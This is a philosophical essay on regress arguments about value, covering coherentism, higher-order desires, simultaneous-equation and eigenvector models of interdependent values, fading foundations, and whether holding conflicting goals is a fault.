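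Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, concludes that the argument shows only that we cannot do without the idea of intrinsic value when we think about moral value, not that anything has it. People can need an idea to make sense of what they are doing and still be wrong about the world. A treasure hunter's plans make no sense unless he supposes that there is treasure, but there may not be any. Tanner's conclusion is therefore easier to defend than the traditional one, that something does have intrinsic value. It would still be too strong if someone could think about what is valuable without supposing that chains of values end.

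### Circles and whole systems

A man who works evening shifts to pay for his car, and keeps the car to get to his shifts, has a chain of values that returns to where it started. The natural objection is that this creates value from nothing. If Anne and Breanna each say they got their sugar from the other, we still don't know where it came from. The shifts and the car could both be valuable or both be worthless, and the same is true of everything in an endless chain.

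The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that coherentists in the theory of knowledge deny that all justified beliefs rest on a foundation. They have a better reply to the regress argument than insisting that circular justification is acceptable. Laurence BonJour held that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a particular belief is justified only because it belongs to a system whose members cohere. On this view, no belief has to get its justification from another particular belief, so the justification isn't circular.

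In *Value Coherence*, Harold (2001) defends a similar theory about values. He argues that the reasons for valuing such things as beauty, happiness and autonomy are interdependent and support one another. To understand an object's value, he says, we should ask whether valuing it coheres with our other values, especially our core ones. He applies this to disputes about preserving wilderness, promoting art and the value of human life without consciousness. A foundationalist who recognises only happiness as a final value has to ask how much happiness a wilderness produces, while Harold can also ask how valuing it fits with valuing beauty or knowledge.

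His theory plausibly explains what is wrong with the shift worker. The shifts and the car support each other, but they have little connection to anything else he cares about, and they take up his evenings. A coherentist can criticise him for this without claiming that every chain must stop at a final value.

But a larger system of the same kind would be no better. Suppose the man also rents a garage to protect the car, and takes a weekend job, which he can reach only by car, to pay for the garage. He now has more values and more connections among them, but still no reason to want any of them. So coherence does not answer the regress of means if everything in the system is merely a means.

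Harold need not claim that it does. Someone can value her friends for their own sake and also have reasons for valuing friendship that draw on her other values. She may think, for example, that friendship makes people more honest with themselves, and that this honesty makes them more autonomous. She doesn't value her friends as a means to honesty or autonomy, so the chain of means ends with them, but her reasons for valuing friendship still connect it to those values. Final values and coherentism are therefore compatible, because final values can end the regress of means while coherentism can answer the regress of reasons.

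The more serious objection is that coherence may not justify a system of values at all. *Coherence and experience* (2010) considers the view that only coherence with a person's other beliefs justifies a belief about what is intrinsically valuable, and finds it inadequate. A person's values might fit together perfectly and still be trivial or cruel. Harold's emphasis on core values could help if there is some independent reason to trust them, but the theory would then have something like a foundation. If they are core values only because many other values depend on them, he avoids a foundation but does not answer the objection.

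Many people would accept a compromise in which some values start out partly justified, perhaps because of what it is like to be in pain or in love, and how well they cohere with other values adds to or reduces that justification. Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks similarly give some elements priority but still allow a person to reject them.

### Endorsing one's own desires

The regress of endorsement arises because people can want things and wish they didn't. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to abstain. The addict has a *second-order* desire, a desire about his desires. He wants the wish to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt thought this makes the wish to abstain the addict's own in a way the craving is not. He called someone with no preferences about which desires move him a "wanton".

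One can ask why the second-order desire should settle the matter. If the addict has to endorse it with a third-order desire, that desire seems to need a fourth. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify *decisively* with one of his desires. His commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, so further questions about what he wants to want have no point.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still desires. The addict could be as much of a wanton about them as other people are about their cravings, and putting one desire above another gives the higher one no special authority. If Frankfurt says the series stops when a person makes a decisive commitment, he still has to explain why stopping there is not arbitrary.

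Watson proposed that what matters is the difference between desiring something and judging it worthwhile. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is best, not which of their desires they would like to act on. On this view, the wish to abstain is the addict's own because he thinks abstaining is worthwhile and doesn't think the same of taking the drug. This describes well how many people see their own addictions. But it turns the regress of endorsement into one of justification, because we can ask what makes abstaining worthwhile. Watson later conceded that the view is also too simple, since people sometimes wholeheartedly do things that they don't judge to be best.

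Frankfurt later offered two better answers. In 1987 he compared making a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking her addition for ever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In 1992 he suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with it, meaning she has no inclination to change how things stand. Being satisfied does not require a further desire that would itself need endorsement.

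This stops the regress, but satisfaction may be too easy to achieve. Someone too exhausted or depressed to want any change would count as identifying with whatever desires they had. It seems to matter why people do not object to their desires, and especially whether they would still not object after thinking about them clearly.

A related regress threatens the view that things are valuable only because people value them. In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn asks whether the act of valuing something has value. If it has none, he finds it hard to see how it could confer value on anything. If it has some, then on this view someone must value that act, and the same question arises about the second act of valuing. He concludes that some things, such as pleasure, are valuable whether or not anyone values them.

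Christine Korsgaard uses a similar argument to reach a different stopping point. In a passage quoted in Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, she traces the goodness of things back to the conditions it depends on and arrives at "rational nature, or the power of rational choice". She then says that rational nature must itself have unconditional value to play this role.

McGinn and Korsgaard both assume that whatever confers value must have value, but conferring a property does not generally require having it. A government can make pieces of paper legal tender without being legal tender, and a joke may be funny because it makes people laugh, although their laughter isn't funny. In Hale's terms, these explanations are not transmissive, so no regress follows from them. Perhaps value is different, but that needs an argument. Someone who believes that valuing confers value can therefore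 resist the regress, as long as she can explain why some acts of valuing confer it and others, such as the craving of an unwilling addict, do not.

### Adopting a final end for a reason

David Schmidtz argued in 1994 that people can have reasons for coming to value things for their own sake. Otherwise, they could choose means to these final ends, but the ends themselves would simply be there. He called some ends *maieutic*, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

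Suppose a student wants a career she will care about. She has to come to care about some kind of work, not just earn a salary or fill her days, and she may do so by taking up nursing and becoming devoted to her patients' recovery. She adopted that end because she wanted something to be devoted to. But when she sits with a patient at three in the morning, she does it for the patient, not in order to have a career she cares about. If she saw her patients only as a means to a meaningful career, she wouldn't be devoted to them, and she wouldn't have achieved her original end.

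A reason for adopting an end can therefore differ from the reason for pursuing it. The student's chain of means stops at her patients' recovery, which she wants for its own sake, but she can still explain why she made it one of her ends. She might even keep the end after the original reason has gone. Someone who took up the cello because she was lonely can still care about music after she makes friends.

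One can then ask why the student wants a career she will care about. Schmidtz's answer starts from ends that people have without choosing them, such as staying alive. Someone with something to live for is more likely to look after herself and to keep going when life is hard, so even a person who at first wanted only to survive would have a reason to find other things to care about. The regress of reasons for adopting ends therefore stops at a desire that most people already have. This does not show that survival is worth wanting, so it will not satisfy a philosopher who demands a justification for every value.

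A maieutic end also doesn't settle which further end to adopt, because teaching or carpentry might have suited the student as well as nursing. She can choose by asking which would best fit what she already values, for example by considering how many evenings each would leave her. Choosing is not always enough, since people can't make themselves care about something by deciding to. But they can try things and see what they come to care about, as the shift worker could start to do by driving to the sea on a Sunday.

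## Values that depend on each other: solving them together

Suppose a man works evening shifts to pay for his car, and keeps the car to get to his shifts. He can't say what either is worth without mentioning the other, but that alone doesn't make their worth impossible to work out. Two unknown numbers can depend on each other and still have definite values, which you can find by solving a pair of simultaneous equations.

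Suppose another man enjoys running, and would give it a value of 1 even if nothing came of it. He also values it because it keeps him in touch with his running club, which adds half of whatever the club is worth to him. He values the club only because it gets him out running, so the club is worth half of whatever running is worth. If *v*₁ is the value of running and *v*₂ the value of the club, then

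*v*₁ = 1 + 0.5*v*₂ and *v*₂ = 0.5*v*₁

The 1 is the *independent part* of running's value, and the two 0.5s are *weights*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *v*₁ = 1 + 0.25*v*₁, so running is worth 1.33 and the club 0.67. These values are a *fixed point*, meaning they stay the same when he recomputes each from the other.

He would get the same answer by following the loop round. Running starts with 1, which gives the club 0.5, which gives running another 0.25, and so on. The total for running is

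1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33

The loop never ends, but each lap adds only a quarter as much as the one before. His starting guess doesn't matter either. If he guesses that running and the club are worth 10 each and keeps recomputing both, he gets 6 and 5, then 3.5 and 3, and after ten rounds both are within 0.01 of the right answer.

If running and going to the club are means to each other, the extra third of a point from the loop is the enjoyment he can expect from later runs. Suppose each run gives him a 50% chance of going to the club, and each visit gives him a 50% chance of going on another run. Each run then has a 25% chance of leading to another, so the expected number of runs, counting the first, is 1.33.

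This explanation doesn't apply when two values only justify each other. If a woman values tolerance partly because she values respect, and respect partly because she values tolerance, going round the loop doesn't produce more of either. She may be counting the same reason twice. For values like hers, it is safer to use the equations to test which valuations fit together than to add up how much value there is.

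### When the weights are too large

If both of the runner's weights were 1, the equations would give *v*₁ = 1 + *v*₁, which no number satisfies. Every run would lead to another, and the series 1 + 1 + 1 + … would go on forever.

If both weights were 1.2, the equations would have a solution, with running worth about −2.27 and the club about −2.73. These negative values make no sense, because he enjoys running, and running and the club each add to the other's value. Following the loop gives 1 + 1.44 + 2.07 + 2.99 and so on, which grows without limit. The solution is an unstable fixed point, so recomputing from any other values would take him further from it.

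For a single loop, the series converges if the product of all the weights is less than 1, ignoring any minus sign. One weight can be large if another is small enough. With weights of 3 and 0.2, for instance, the product is 0.6, and running is worth 2.5 and the club 0.5.

For any number of values, we can write

*v* = *b* + *Wv*

where *v* is the list of values, *b* the list of their independent parts, and *W* a table, or matrix, of the weights. Following every path of dependence gives the series *b* + *Wb* + *W*²*b* and so on. This converges for every choice of *b* exactly when all the *eigenvalues* of *W* are less than 1 in size. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list *x*, not all zeros, satisfies *Wx* = λ*x*, so that applying the weights to *x* simply multiplies it by λ. A simpler test is often enough. If the weights that each value receives from the others add up to less than 1,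 again ignoring minus signs, the series converges.

Checking the loops one at a time is not enough. Suppose three values each have an independent part of 1, and each depends on the other two with a weight of 0.6. The product of the weights round any loop is 0.36 or less. Two such values alone would be worth 2.5 each. With all three, each value satisfies *v* = 1 + 1.2*v*, so the only solution is −5 and the series diverges. As with the goals of the woman who has ten spare hours, the problem does not show up in any pair.

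Weights can also be negative when one value counts against another. If two values each start at 1 and each is reduced by half of the other's final value, both end up at about 0.67.

### Removing the independent part

If the runner stopped enjoying running for its own sake, his equations would be *v*₁ = 0.5*v*₂ and *v*₂ = 0.5*v*₁. The only solution is zero for both. However much he valued running and the club at first, he would value them less each time he recomputed.

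The shift worker's shifts and car can have value only if his weights multiply to exactly 1. For example, if the shifts and the car are worth the same as each other, both could be worth 1, or 100, or nothing, because the equations determine the ratio between the two values but not their size. Even in this balanced case, a circle of means leaves open whether its members are valuable. If any value is lost on the way round, they must all be worthless.

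Sometimes ratios are enough. Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality*, describes how search engines use them to rank web pages. Sergey Brin and Larry Page's PageRank method starts from the idea that a page is important if important pages link to it. Suppose page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A, and each page divides its importance equally among its links. If A has an importance of 1, then B has 0.5, C has 0.5 from A and another 0.5 from B, and A gets its 1 back from C. Doubling all three numbers also works and leaves the ranking the same, with A and C tied above B. A list like this, which applying the weights leaves unchanged or multiplies by a single number, is called an *eigenvector*.

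If the web consisted of two groups of pages with no links between them, we couldn't tell from the links how the groups compare in importance. Brin and Page's published formula avoids this problem by giving every page a little importance that doesn't depend on links.

As a student, Aaronson wondered whether the same method could make a circular definition of morality work: a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Years later, his student Tyler Singer-Clark tried it on computer programs playing a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or defect. On a scale from 0 to 1, where cooperating with a bad player never lowers a score, the program that always cooperated ranked first. On a scale from −1 to 1, where punishing bad players raises a score, that program ranked below the median, and a program that retaliated only after two defections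 in a row ranked first. The program that always defected ranked last on both scales.

Aaronson also gives a case where the method fails badly. Suppose 98% of people are always kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature, and the 2% are likewise kind to each other and cruel to the majority. Both scales rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil, even though the two groups behave the same way and differ only in size. The same could happen with a person's values. If she has many values connected with status, all supporting one another, and only two connected with honesty, an eigenvector would favour status because more values are connected with it.

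The method also needs a judgment that it can't supply. An imagined modern-day Plato in a book by Rebecca Goldstein argues that choosing between versions of such a measure is already a moral choice, and Aaronson agrees. But he adds that Google's engineers also needed a prior notion of importance to judge their rankings, which were still very useful. *EigenBench* applies the idea to AI models that judge one another. It assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness, which is plausible but can't be tested by the calculation itself.

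An endless chain of means has a different problem. Suppose each thing is worth half as much as the next thing it leads to, and nothing has any value of its own. If the first is worth 1, the second must be worth 2, the third 4, and the twenty-first more than a million. If there is any limit to how valuable things can be, the first must be worth nothing. An infinitist could avoid this by setting every weight to exactly 1, so that each thing is worth as much as the next, but then everything in the chain could equally well be worthless, as with the shifts and the car.

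### Is the independent part final value under another name?

If every value in a convergent system comes from the independent parts, then a loop among the values of means rests on final values. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number, and only the final number earns points. Each turn, she can choose an operation such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. From 23 she can reach 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23, so having 23 on one turn is worth as much as the best of those four on the next turn. Conditions like this one are the same whatever the final numbers are worth, and they would still hold if 10 were added to every value on every turn. They describe how value passes back from the end of the game, but the scoring rules determine how much value there is.

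A value's independent part can still include instrumental value, because it is independent only of the other values in the equations. If the runner forgets to list the prize money he hopes to win, its contribution will be included in the independent value of 1 he gives to running. He could correct this by adding money to the list.

The independent part may also represent initial credibility rather than value. Someone who thinks that values justify one another may give each some credibility at the start, perhaps because it has survived years of reflection. That can be as good a reason to trust a value she holds only for the sake of another as one she holds for its own sake.

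Conversely, final value can depend on other things. Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan is valuable for its own sake because of its role in people's lives. An equation would record that role as a contribution from other values, but on her view the role is a condition of the pan's final value, not something the pan is a means to. The equations show what a value depends on, but not what kind of dependence it is.

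Nor does every possible system need an independent part. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss a pair of equations in which each value is the square root of the other:

*v*₁ = √*v*₂ and *v*₂ = √*v*₁

Both values can be 0, or both can be 1. If both start at 0.01, repeatedly recomputing them gives 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, and so on towards 1. So a loop can sustain a definite amount of value without getting any of it from outside.

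This rule would help the shift worker if his values followed it. But the square root of 0.01 is ten times as large as 0.01, so the rule makes each thing worth ten times as much as what it is for. It is hard to see why a car should be worth ten times as much as its only use. So the argument for an independent part depends on how one value contributes to another, and anyone who wants to do without an independent part has to defend an unusual rule.

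### Chains whose far end stops mattering

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, defend endless chains of reasons for beliefs with a similar calculation. One of their examples is a bacterium called Barbara, who may have a trait that her mother had, and whose mother may have had it from hers. Suppose a bacterium has a 99% chance of having the trait if its mother has it and a 4% chance if she doesn't. If the mother's chance is *p*, the daughter's is

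0.99*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.04 + 0.95*p*

This has the same form as the runner's equations, with an independent part of 0.04 and a weight of 0.95. The table shows Barbara's chance of having the trait when the earliest known ancestor has a 70% or 95% chance.

| Generations between Barbara and that ancestor | If the ancestor's chance is 70% | If the ancestor's chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 93.5% |
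| 10 | 74.3% | 88.5% |
| 50 | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| no end | 80% | 80% |

The ancestor matters less as the chain gets longer, an effect Atkinson and Peijnenburg call "fading foundations". In an endless chain, Barbara's chance depends only on the links.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that a belief supported by an endless chain of merely probable reasons would have a probability of zero. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that Lewis had left out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. Lewis would be right if a bacterium could get the trait only from its mother. Barbara's chance of having it would then be multiplied by 0.99 with every generation, and would be below 0.005% after 1,000 generations.

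A chain's foundation keeps its influence, however distant it is, if the links become more reliable quickly enough along the chain. With weights of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product of all the weights never falls below a half. In the extreme case, each claim logically follows from the next and is false if the next is false. The first claim is then exactly as probable as the last, and if there is no last claim, the first claim's probability is undetermined. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call such chains exceptional. They also find that loops normally give the same result as endless chains. This may be because going round a loop for ever, as in the runner's case, is like following an endless chain of running, club, running, club and so on.

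In an endless chain of values that depend on each other, a member's influence on the first can fade with distance. Suppose each member is worth 0.1 by itself and also gets 0.9 of the value of the next. Every member is then worth 1, and the first gets less than 0.003% of the value of the hundredth member after it. So each member of an endless chain can have a definite value without a final member that supplies it.

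This helps an infinitist about values only to a limited extent, because each member of that chain has some value apart from what follows it. If that value is final, she has accepted the usual conclusion of the regress argument, that some things are valuable for their own sake. Means also differ from beliefs. Barbara can have the trait even if her mother lacked it, but a mere means to something worthless is worthless too. For mere means, the number corresponding to the 4% is therefore zero, and Lewis's argument succeeds.

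### People who care about each other's happiness

Economists use the same equations to study people who care about one another. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when people whose utilities depend on each other's have definite preferences about who should get what. He uses *dominant-diagonal* matrices, which generalise the simple test that each person receives less than 1 in total weight from everyone else. He shows that the theory extends to infinitely many people, which makes it useful for studying generations that care about their descendants.

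If each generation gets a utility of 1 from its own consumption and adds half of its children's utility, every generation has a utility of 2. If each cares about its parents as well as its children, with a weight of 0.4 for each, the utility is 5. With weights of 0.6, the total weight is 1.2 and the feedback grows without limit, so the model cannot determine how happy people are. Real people who love each other this much do not become infinitely happy, probably because the weights fall as happiness rises.

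Ray and Vohra call a system of such utilities *coherent* when it gives everyone exactly one utility for each combination of actions, and when recomputing very large utilities makes them smaller. This sense is narrower than the one philosophers use, but it rules out the same failures as the runner's equations. They quote an example from the economist David Pearce, in which each of two people has a utility equal to their own enjoyment plus twice the other's utility. If the first loses one unit of enjoyment, she should become one unit less happy. That makes the second two units less happy, which in turn makes the first another four units less happy. Yet the algebraic solution implies that both become happier.

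Ray and Vohra prove a theorem about these systems. Suppose each person's utility depends only on her own action and the others' utilities, and varies continuously with those utilities. Suppose also that the system is coherent and stays so when some people's utilities are held fixed. Then whenever nobody can do better by changing only her own action, no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This is true whether people love or hate each other. Part of the reason is that a person's action affects others only through her own utility. When she is doing as well as she can, a slight change in her action hardly affects her utility, so it hardly affects anyone else's. Ray and Vohra stress that this is only an intuition, and their proof uses a different argument.

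The theorem fails without coherence. Suppose Hatfield and McCoy each drink an amount of whiskey between 0 and 1, and each man's utility is the amount he drinks minus twice the other's utility. Solving the two equations together gives each a utility of −1/3 of his own amount plus 2/3 of the other's. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank the full amount. If they subtracted only half of the other's utility, both would drink the full amount and get 2/3.

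This result may not settle conflicts among the goals of a person or an institution. It would apply to a company whose departments each cared only about their own work and how satisfied the other departments were. But departments usually also want the same money, and one department's spending affects the others directly. The two Swedish agencies that wanted different temperatures were in this position, since each cared about the temperature of the room and not about the other agency's satisfaction. Ray and Vohra show that many games with wasteful outcomes can be rewritten so that people seem to respond only to each other's utilities, but the rewritten system breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

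Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) object in *On pure altruism* that models of this kind depend on scales of utility that nobody can observe. Suppose a mother has £100 and wants to maximise the money she keeps plus her daughter's utility. If the daughter's utility from *m* pounds is 10√*m*, the mother should give her £25. If it is 20√*m*, she should give her all £100. Both formulas describe a daughter who prefers more money to less, so the daughter's choices would not show which formula is right.

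The runner faces this problem when he says that the club contributes half its value to running. His statement has a clear meaning only if he can measure both values in a common unit. He may be able to, just as the woman with three job offers was able to put a price on her free time. If he can only rank the values, he cannot use the equations without adding information that his preferences do not contain.

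Dziewulski and Woźny avoid scales by describing how a parent's preferences change with her child's. They call her preferences *core* if she follows them whenever the child is indifferent between the options. This suggests a way to look for an independent part without numbers. To learn what the runner cares about in running apart from the club, one can ask him to choose between two runs that don't affect the club.

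### Values about other values

People also have views about their own values. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, wishes he did not crave the drug. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems might learn what people want, has proposed treating such views as values too. One value can then add weight to another by endorsing it, or reduce its weight by opposing it.

Suppose a woman's ambition starts with a strength of 2 and her modesty with a strength of 1, and her modesty opposes her ambition with a weight of 0.5. Her ambition falls to 1.5 and her modesty stays at 1. If her ambition also opposes her modesty with the same weight, the equations are

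*a* = 2 − 0.5*m* and *m* = 1 − 0.5*a*

The solution is *a* = 2 and *m* = 0. Her ambition keeps its full strength and her modesty disappears. This may describe some ambitious people correctly, but it is a doubtful way to decide what the woman ought to value. Her ambition gains by condemning her modesty, and using these equations assumes, without argument, that a value should have this power.

There can also be several solutions if no value is allowed to fall below zero. Suppose two values each start at 1 and each opposes the other with a weight of 2. Either one can have its full strength while the other has none, or both can have a strength of 1/3. The solution with both at 1/3 is unstable. Suppose the first value rises slightly, to 0.34, and the person then recomputes the second, then the first, and keeps alternating. The second falls to 0.32, the first rises to 0.36, and soon the first has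 its full strength and the second has none.

A value can even refer to itself. Suppose a man distrusts strong convictions, and this distrust is one of his convictions. If its strength *v* starts at 1 and is reduced by half of *v*, then *v* = 1 − 0.5*v*, which gives about 0.67, so he can consistently distrust his distrust a little. But if he must accept or reject it completely, and he accepts it exactly when he rejects it, no answer is consistent. Allowing degrees restores a solution, because *v* = 1 − *v* when *v* is 0.5. However, if he starts at 0 and keeps recomputing *v*, it alternates between 1 and 0 and never reaches 0.5.

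One way to avoid self-reference is to sort values into levels. Values at the lowest level concern outcomes, and values at each higher level endorse or oppose only those on the level below. With a fixed number of levels, there is exactly one answer. But if one keeps adding levels, the answer may alternate in the same way, depending on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

Self-reference need not cause trouble by itself. *drocta comments on Values Form a Shifting Landscape* notes that a model can let every value rate every value, including itself. Such a model is only a table with a number for each pair. Requiring every possible set of ratings to belong to some value is much more demanding. With ten values, there are 1,024 ways to approve or disapprove of each, so most sets of ratings would belong to none of the ten.

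All these models still have fixed rules for combining values. In *Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski, writing as abramdemski (2020), wants those rules to be open to revision too. What a person should do depends on her goals and beliefs, but she can be unsure how to combine them, unsure how to settle that, and so on. In Demski's view, no level is the ultimate standard for the others. A person's process for changing her mind includes beliefs about what makes such a process legitimate, and she can change those beliefs too. Demski grants that a description of the person's brain has to stop somewhere, but thinks she can always ask further questions about her reasons.

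This is a criticism of fixed measures of coherence, including the weighted constraints that Thagard and Verbeurgt use. A person who accepts the division with the highest score can still ask whether the score measures anything worth having. Demski does not object to circular justification itself and regards it as a simple kind of infinite regress.

A commenter called Bunthut objected that finding a fixed point requires a formal system with its own assumptions, so the system cannot revise everything. If it could, only physics would limit what it might become. In reply, abramdemski compared the proposal to a programmable computer, whose hardware stays fixed but places few limits on the programs it can run. The comparison answers the objection that the proposal is impossible, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about limits, because a computer can run bad programs as well as good ones.

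Even a small amount of revision can remove the guarantees that fixed weights provide. Suppose a woman's other values give loyalty a value of 1, and she also judges loyalty by its own standards. The more she values loyalty, the more weight she gives to that judgment. If the weight is 0.16*v*, then

*v* = 1 + 0.16*v* × *v*

This has two solutions, 1.25 and 5. If she starts between 0 and 5, recomputing brings her to 1.25, but if she starts above 5, her loyalty grows without limit. If the weight were 0.3*v* instead, there would be no solution. She could restore a single stable answer by deciding that her loyalty should not affect how much weight she gives loyalty, but she would need a reason for that rule, and a very loyal person might not accept it.

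## Is it a fault to hold conflicting values?

Goals can conflict even when each is reasonable, as they do for the woman with ten spare hours. To decide whether holding them together is still a fault, we need to know how conflict harms people and what they would have to give up to avoid it.

### What conflict costs

People set goals because they think doing so will help them achieve what they want. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that two goals can each be precise and practical but guide action in opposite directions. Suppose a council wants to plant trees along its main road and also wants to widen the road. If the parks department plants the trees in spring and the highways department digs them up in autumn, the council has wasted the money it spent on them.

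Institutions are especially prone to holding conflicting goals. According to Edvardsson Björnberg, national governments regularly set goals and leave regional and local authorities to carry them out, without saying which goals take priority. The authorities' work then tends to be fragmented and badly coordinated.

Conflict may also make people unhappy. Edvardsson Björnberg cites the philosopher Henry Richardson, who thinks that people pursue happiness much more successfully if they put their ends in some order, though happiness does not by definition require coherent ends. This claim is partly empirical, so psychologists can test it.

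### Are people with conflicting goals less happy?

Robert Emmons and Laura King published an early test in *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988). Across two studies, 88 undergraduates each listed 15 "personal strivings", the things they were typically trying to do, and rated how much these conflicted and how ambivalent they felt about each. Students who reported more conflict tended to report more negative emotion, depression and psychosomatic complaints, and to have had more illnesses and health centre visits over the past year. At a follow-up a year later, the ratings had stayed stable and predicted psychosomatic complaints over time. A third study sampled students' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. Students were less likely to act on conflicting strivings but spent more time thinking about them.

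Later research gives weaker evidence that goal conflict is harmful. *Goal conflict and well-being* (Kelly, Mansell and Wood, 2015) reviewed the evidence on four related matters, including goal conflict and ambivalence, and concluded that goal conflict impedes well-being but that the evidence for this was the weakest of the four. *The Role of Inter-goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology* (Iszard, 2021) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal as further evidence that people with more goal conflict have more depression and negative emotion and function less well. Iszard's own review of ten studies found small to medium correlations between goal conflict and symptoms of depression. The results were mixed, and the studies that followed people over time did not support the claim that conflict causes depression.

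The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults. Goal conflict and ambivalence about goals were each associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse over a month, which may be too short to see an effect.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, surveyed 846 college students in China. Goal conflict had a correlation of −0.07 with life satisfaction, accounting for only about 0.5% of the variation, and 0.38 with mixed emotions, accounting for about 14%. Sun and colleagues conclude that conflict makes people less satisfied only when it causes mixed emotions. But the students answered all the questions in about ten minutes, so the survey cannot show whether the conflict or the emotions came first.

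Such correlations have several possible explanations other than conflict making people unhappy. Depression can make an ordinary week look impossible, so that goals seem to conflict more than they do. Poverty can cause both conflict and unhappiness, since someone who can't afford both rent and a winter coat has conflicting goals and must go without one of them.

Measures of goal conflict are imperfect too. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) describes the research as scattered because researchers use such different methods and terms. According to Iszard, most researchers ask people to rate how each of their goals affects each of the others. The woman with ten hours could truthfully report that no two of her goals conflict, and the researchers would miss her problem.

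Even if psychologists proved that conflict between goals makes people unhappy, that wouldn't show that people should have fewer goals. To find out whether the woman would be happier without the orchestra, we would have to compare how happy she is with and without it, but these studies mostly compare people who report a lot of conflict with people who report little. Someone whose only goal is to finish a jigsaw puzzle has no conflict between goals, but he would probably be better off with more goals.

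### In defence of conflicting goals

Edvardsson Björnberg argues that having conflicting goals is not always irrational, and she gives three reasons. The first is that people often can't tell in advance whether their goals conflict. Goals that seemed compatible may come into conflict when circumstances change, and people may later find a way to achieve goals that used to conflict. So it can be sensible to keep both goals for a while, though this doesn't help someone who knows she has to choose between them by a deadline.

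Her second reason is that conflict is a fact of life. Governments have economic goals that conflict with their social goals, and some researchers model organisations as "organized anarchies" with unclear and inconsistent goals. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a fault can be common. Many people unwisely put off their tax returns, for example. But if no government could make its goals perfectly coherent, we could not criticise one much for failing to do so.

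The third reason is that a life without conflict would not be desirable. To be sure of avoiding conflict, people would have to avoid any goal that involved a real commitment. Edvardsson Björnberg compares this with Sven Ove Hansson's argument about moral dilemmas. Almost any commitment to another person increases the risk of a dilemma. Someone with two friends, for example, may have to miss one's wedding to attend the other's. But a community of people who avoided commitments would hardly be a community.

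Hansson's argument shows that risking a conflict is often worthwhile. It does not excuse a man who agrees to be best man at two weddings when he knows they are at the same time. He could have had both friendships without making both promises, and now he will have to let one friend down.

The philosopher Patricia Marino argued in 2009 that desires that could not both be satisfied under any circumstances are not necessarily worse than desires that merely happen to conflict. Suppose a mother wants her grown-up son to leave home and also wants him to stay. She may simply want both things, rather than wanting his independence and his company, which she could have if he moved in next door. She then has the same practical problem as someone who can afford a holiday or a car but not both, because each of them has to do without something she wants. Marino's view fits well with Bratman's theory, which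 requires intentions, but not desires, to be consistent.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in 1992 that coherence has only limited relevance to the law. Legislatures make laws over many decades, often by compromise between parties with different aims, so it would be misleading to present all of a country's laws as expressing one set of principles. Raz also thought that morality contains many independent values, so even an ideal legal system might not be unified. He did see a place for coherence within particular areas of law. This seems right, because citizens need to be able to obey both the tax rules and the planning rules, but they don't need the two sets to share a purpose.

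### Does every conflict need an answer?

Many moral philosophers have wanted more unity than Raz did. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, says that a moral theory is coherent in the sense they have in mind if it meets three requirements:

- *Consistency.* Its principles never give conflicting directives, even in situations that have not arisen.
- *Connectedness.* Every principle is connected to all the others by a path of justification.
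- *Completeness.* It answers every moral question that it recognises as legitimate.

Sayre-McCord argues that only a theory with a single first principle can meet all three. Suppose a theory has two first principles, to keep promises and to help people in danger. These can conflict, so the theory needs a rule about which comes first. If the rule justifies the two principles, the rule is the real first principle. If it doesn't, Sayre-McCord says, the theory is not connected. One could instead write the two principles so that they never apply to the same situation, but he thinks this amounts to one long principle.

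A single principle is not always enough to avoid conflict, since someone whose only principle is to keep promises may make two promises that they cannot both keep. Traditional utilitarianism does meet all three requirements, because it settles every question by what would produce the most good.

But Sayre-McCord seems to overlook that the two principles might justify the rule. Promises matter partly because people need to be able to rely on one another, and people in danger need this most. So the reasons behind both principles may support a rule that rescuing someone comes before keeping a lunch appointment. The theory would still have two first principles, and the rule would connect them. Completeness would be harder to achieve, because the two principles might not support any particular rule about less obvious cases.

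Sayre-McCord does not think that people should require coherence of the theories they actually use. Suppose that the correct moral theory is coherent and that our own theory is not perfectly correct. If ours is also coherent, it answers every question the correct theory answers. Since the two theories differ, ours must give at least one wrong answer or one wrong reason for an answer. A consistent theory with gaps, however, could be right about everything it covers. Sayre-McCord concludes that the coherence of a working theory is a reason to distrust it.

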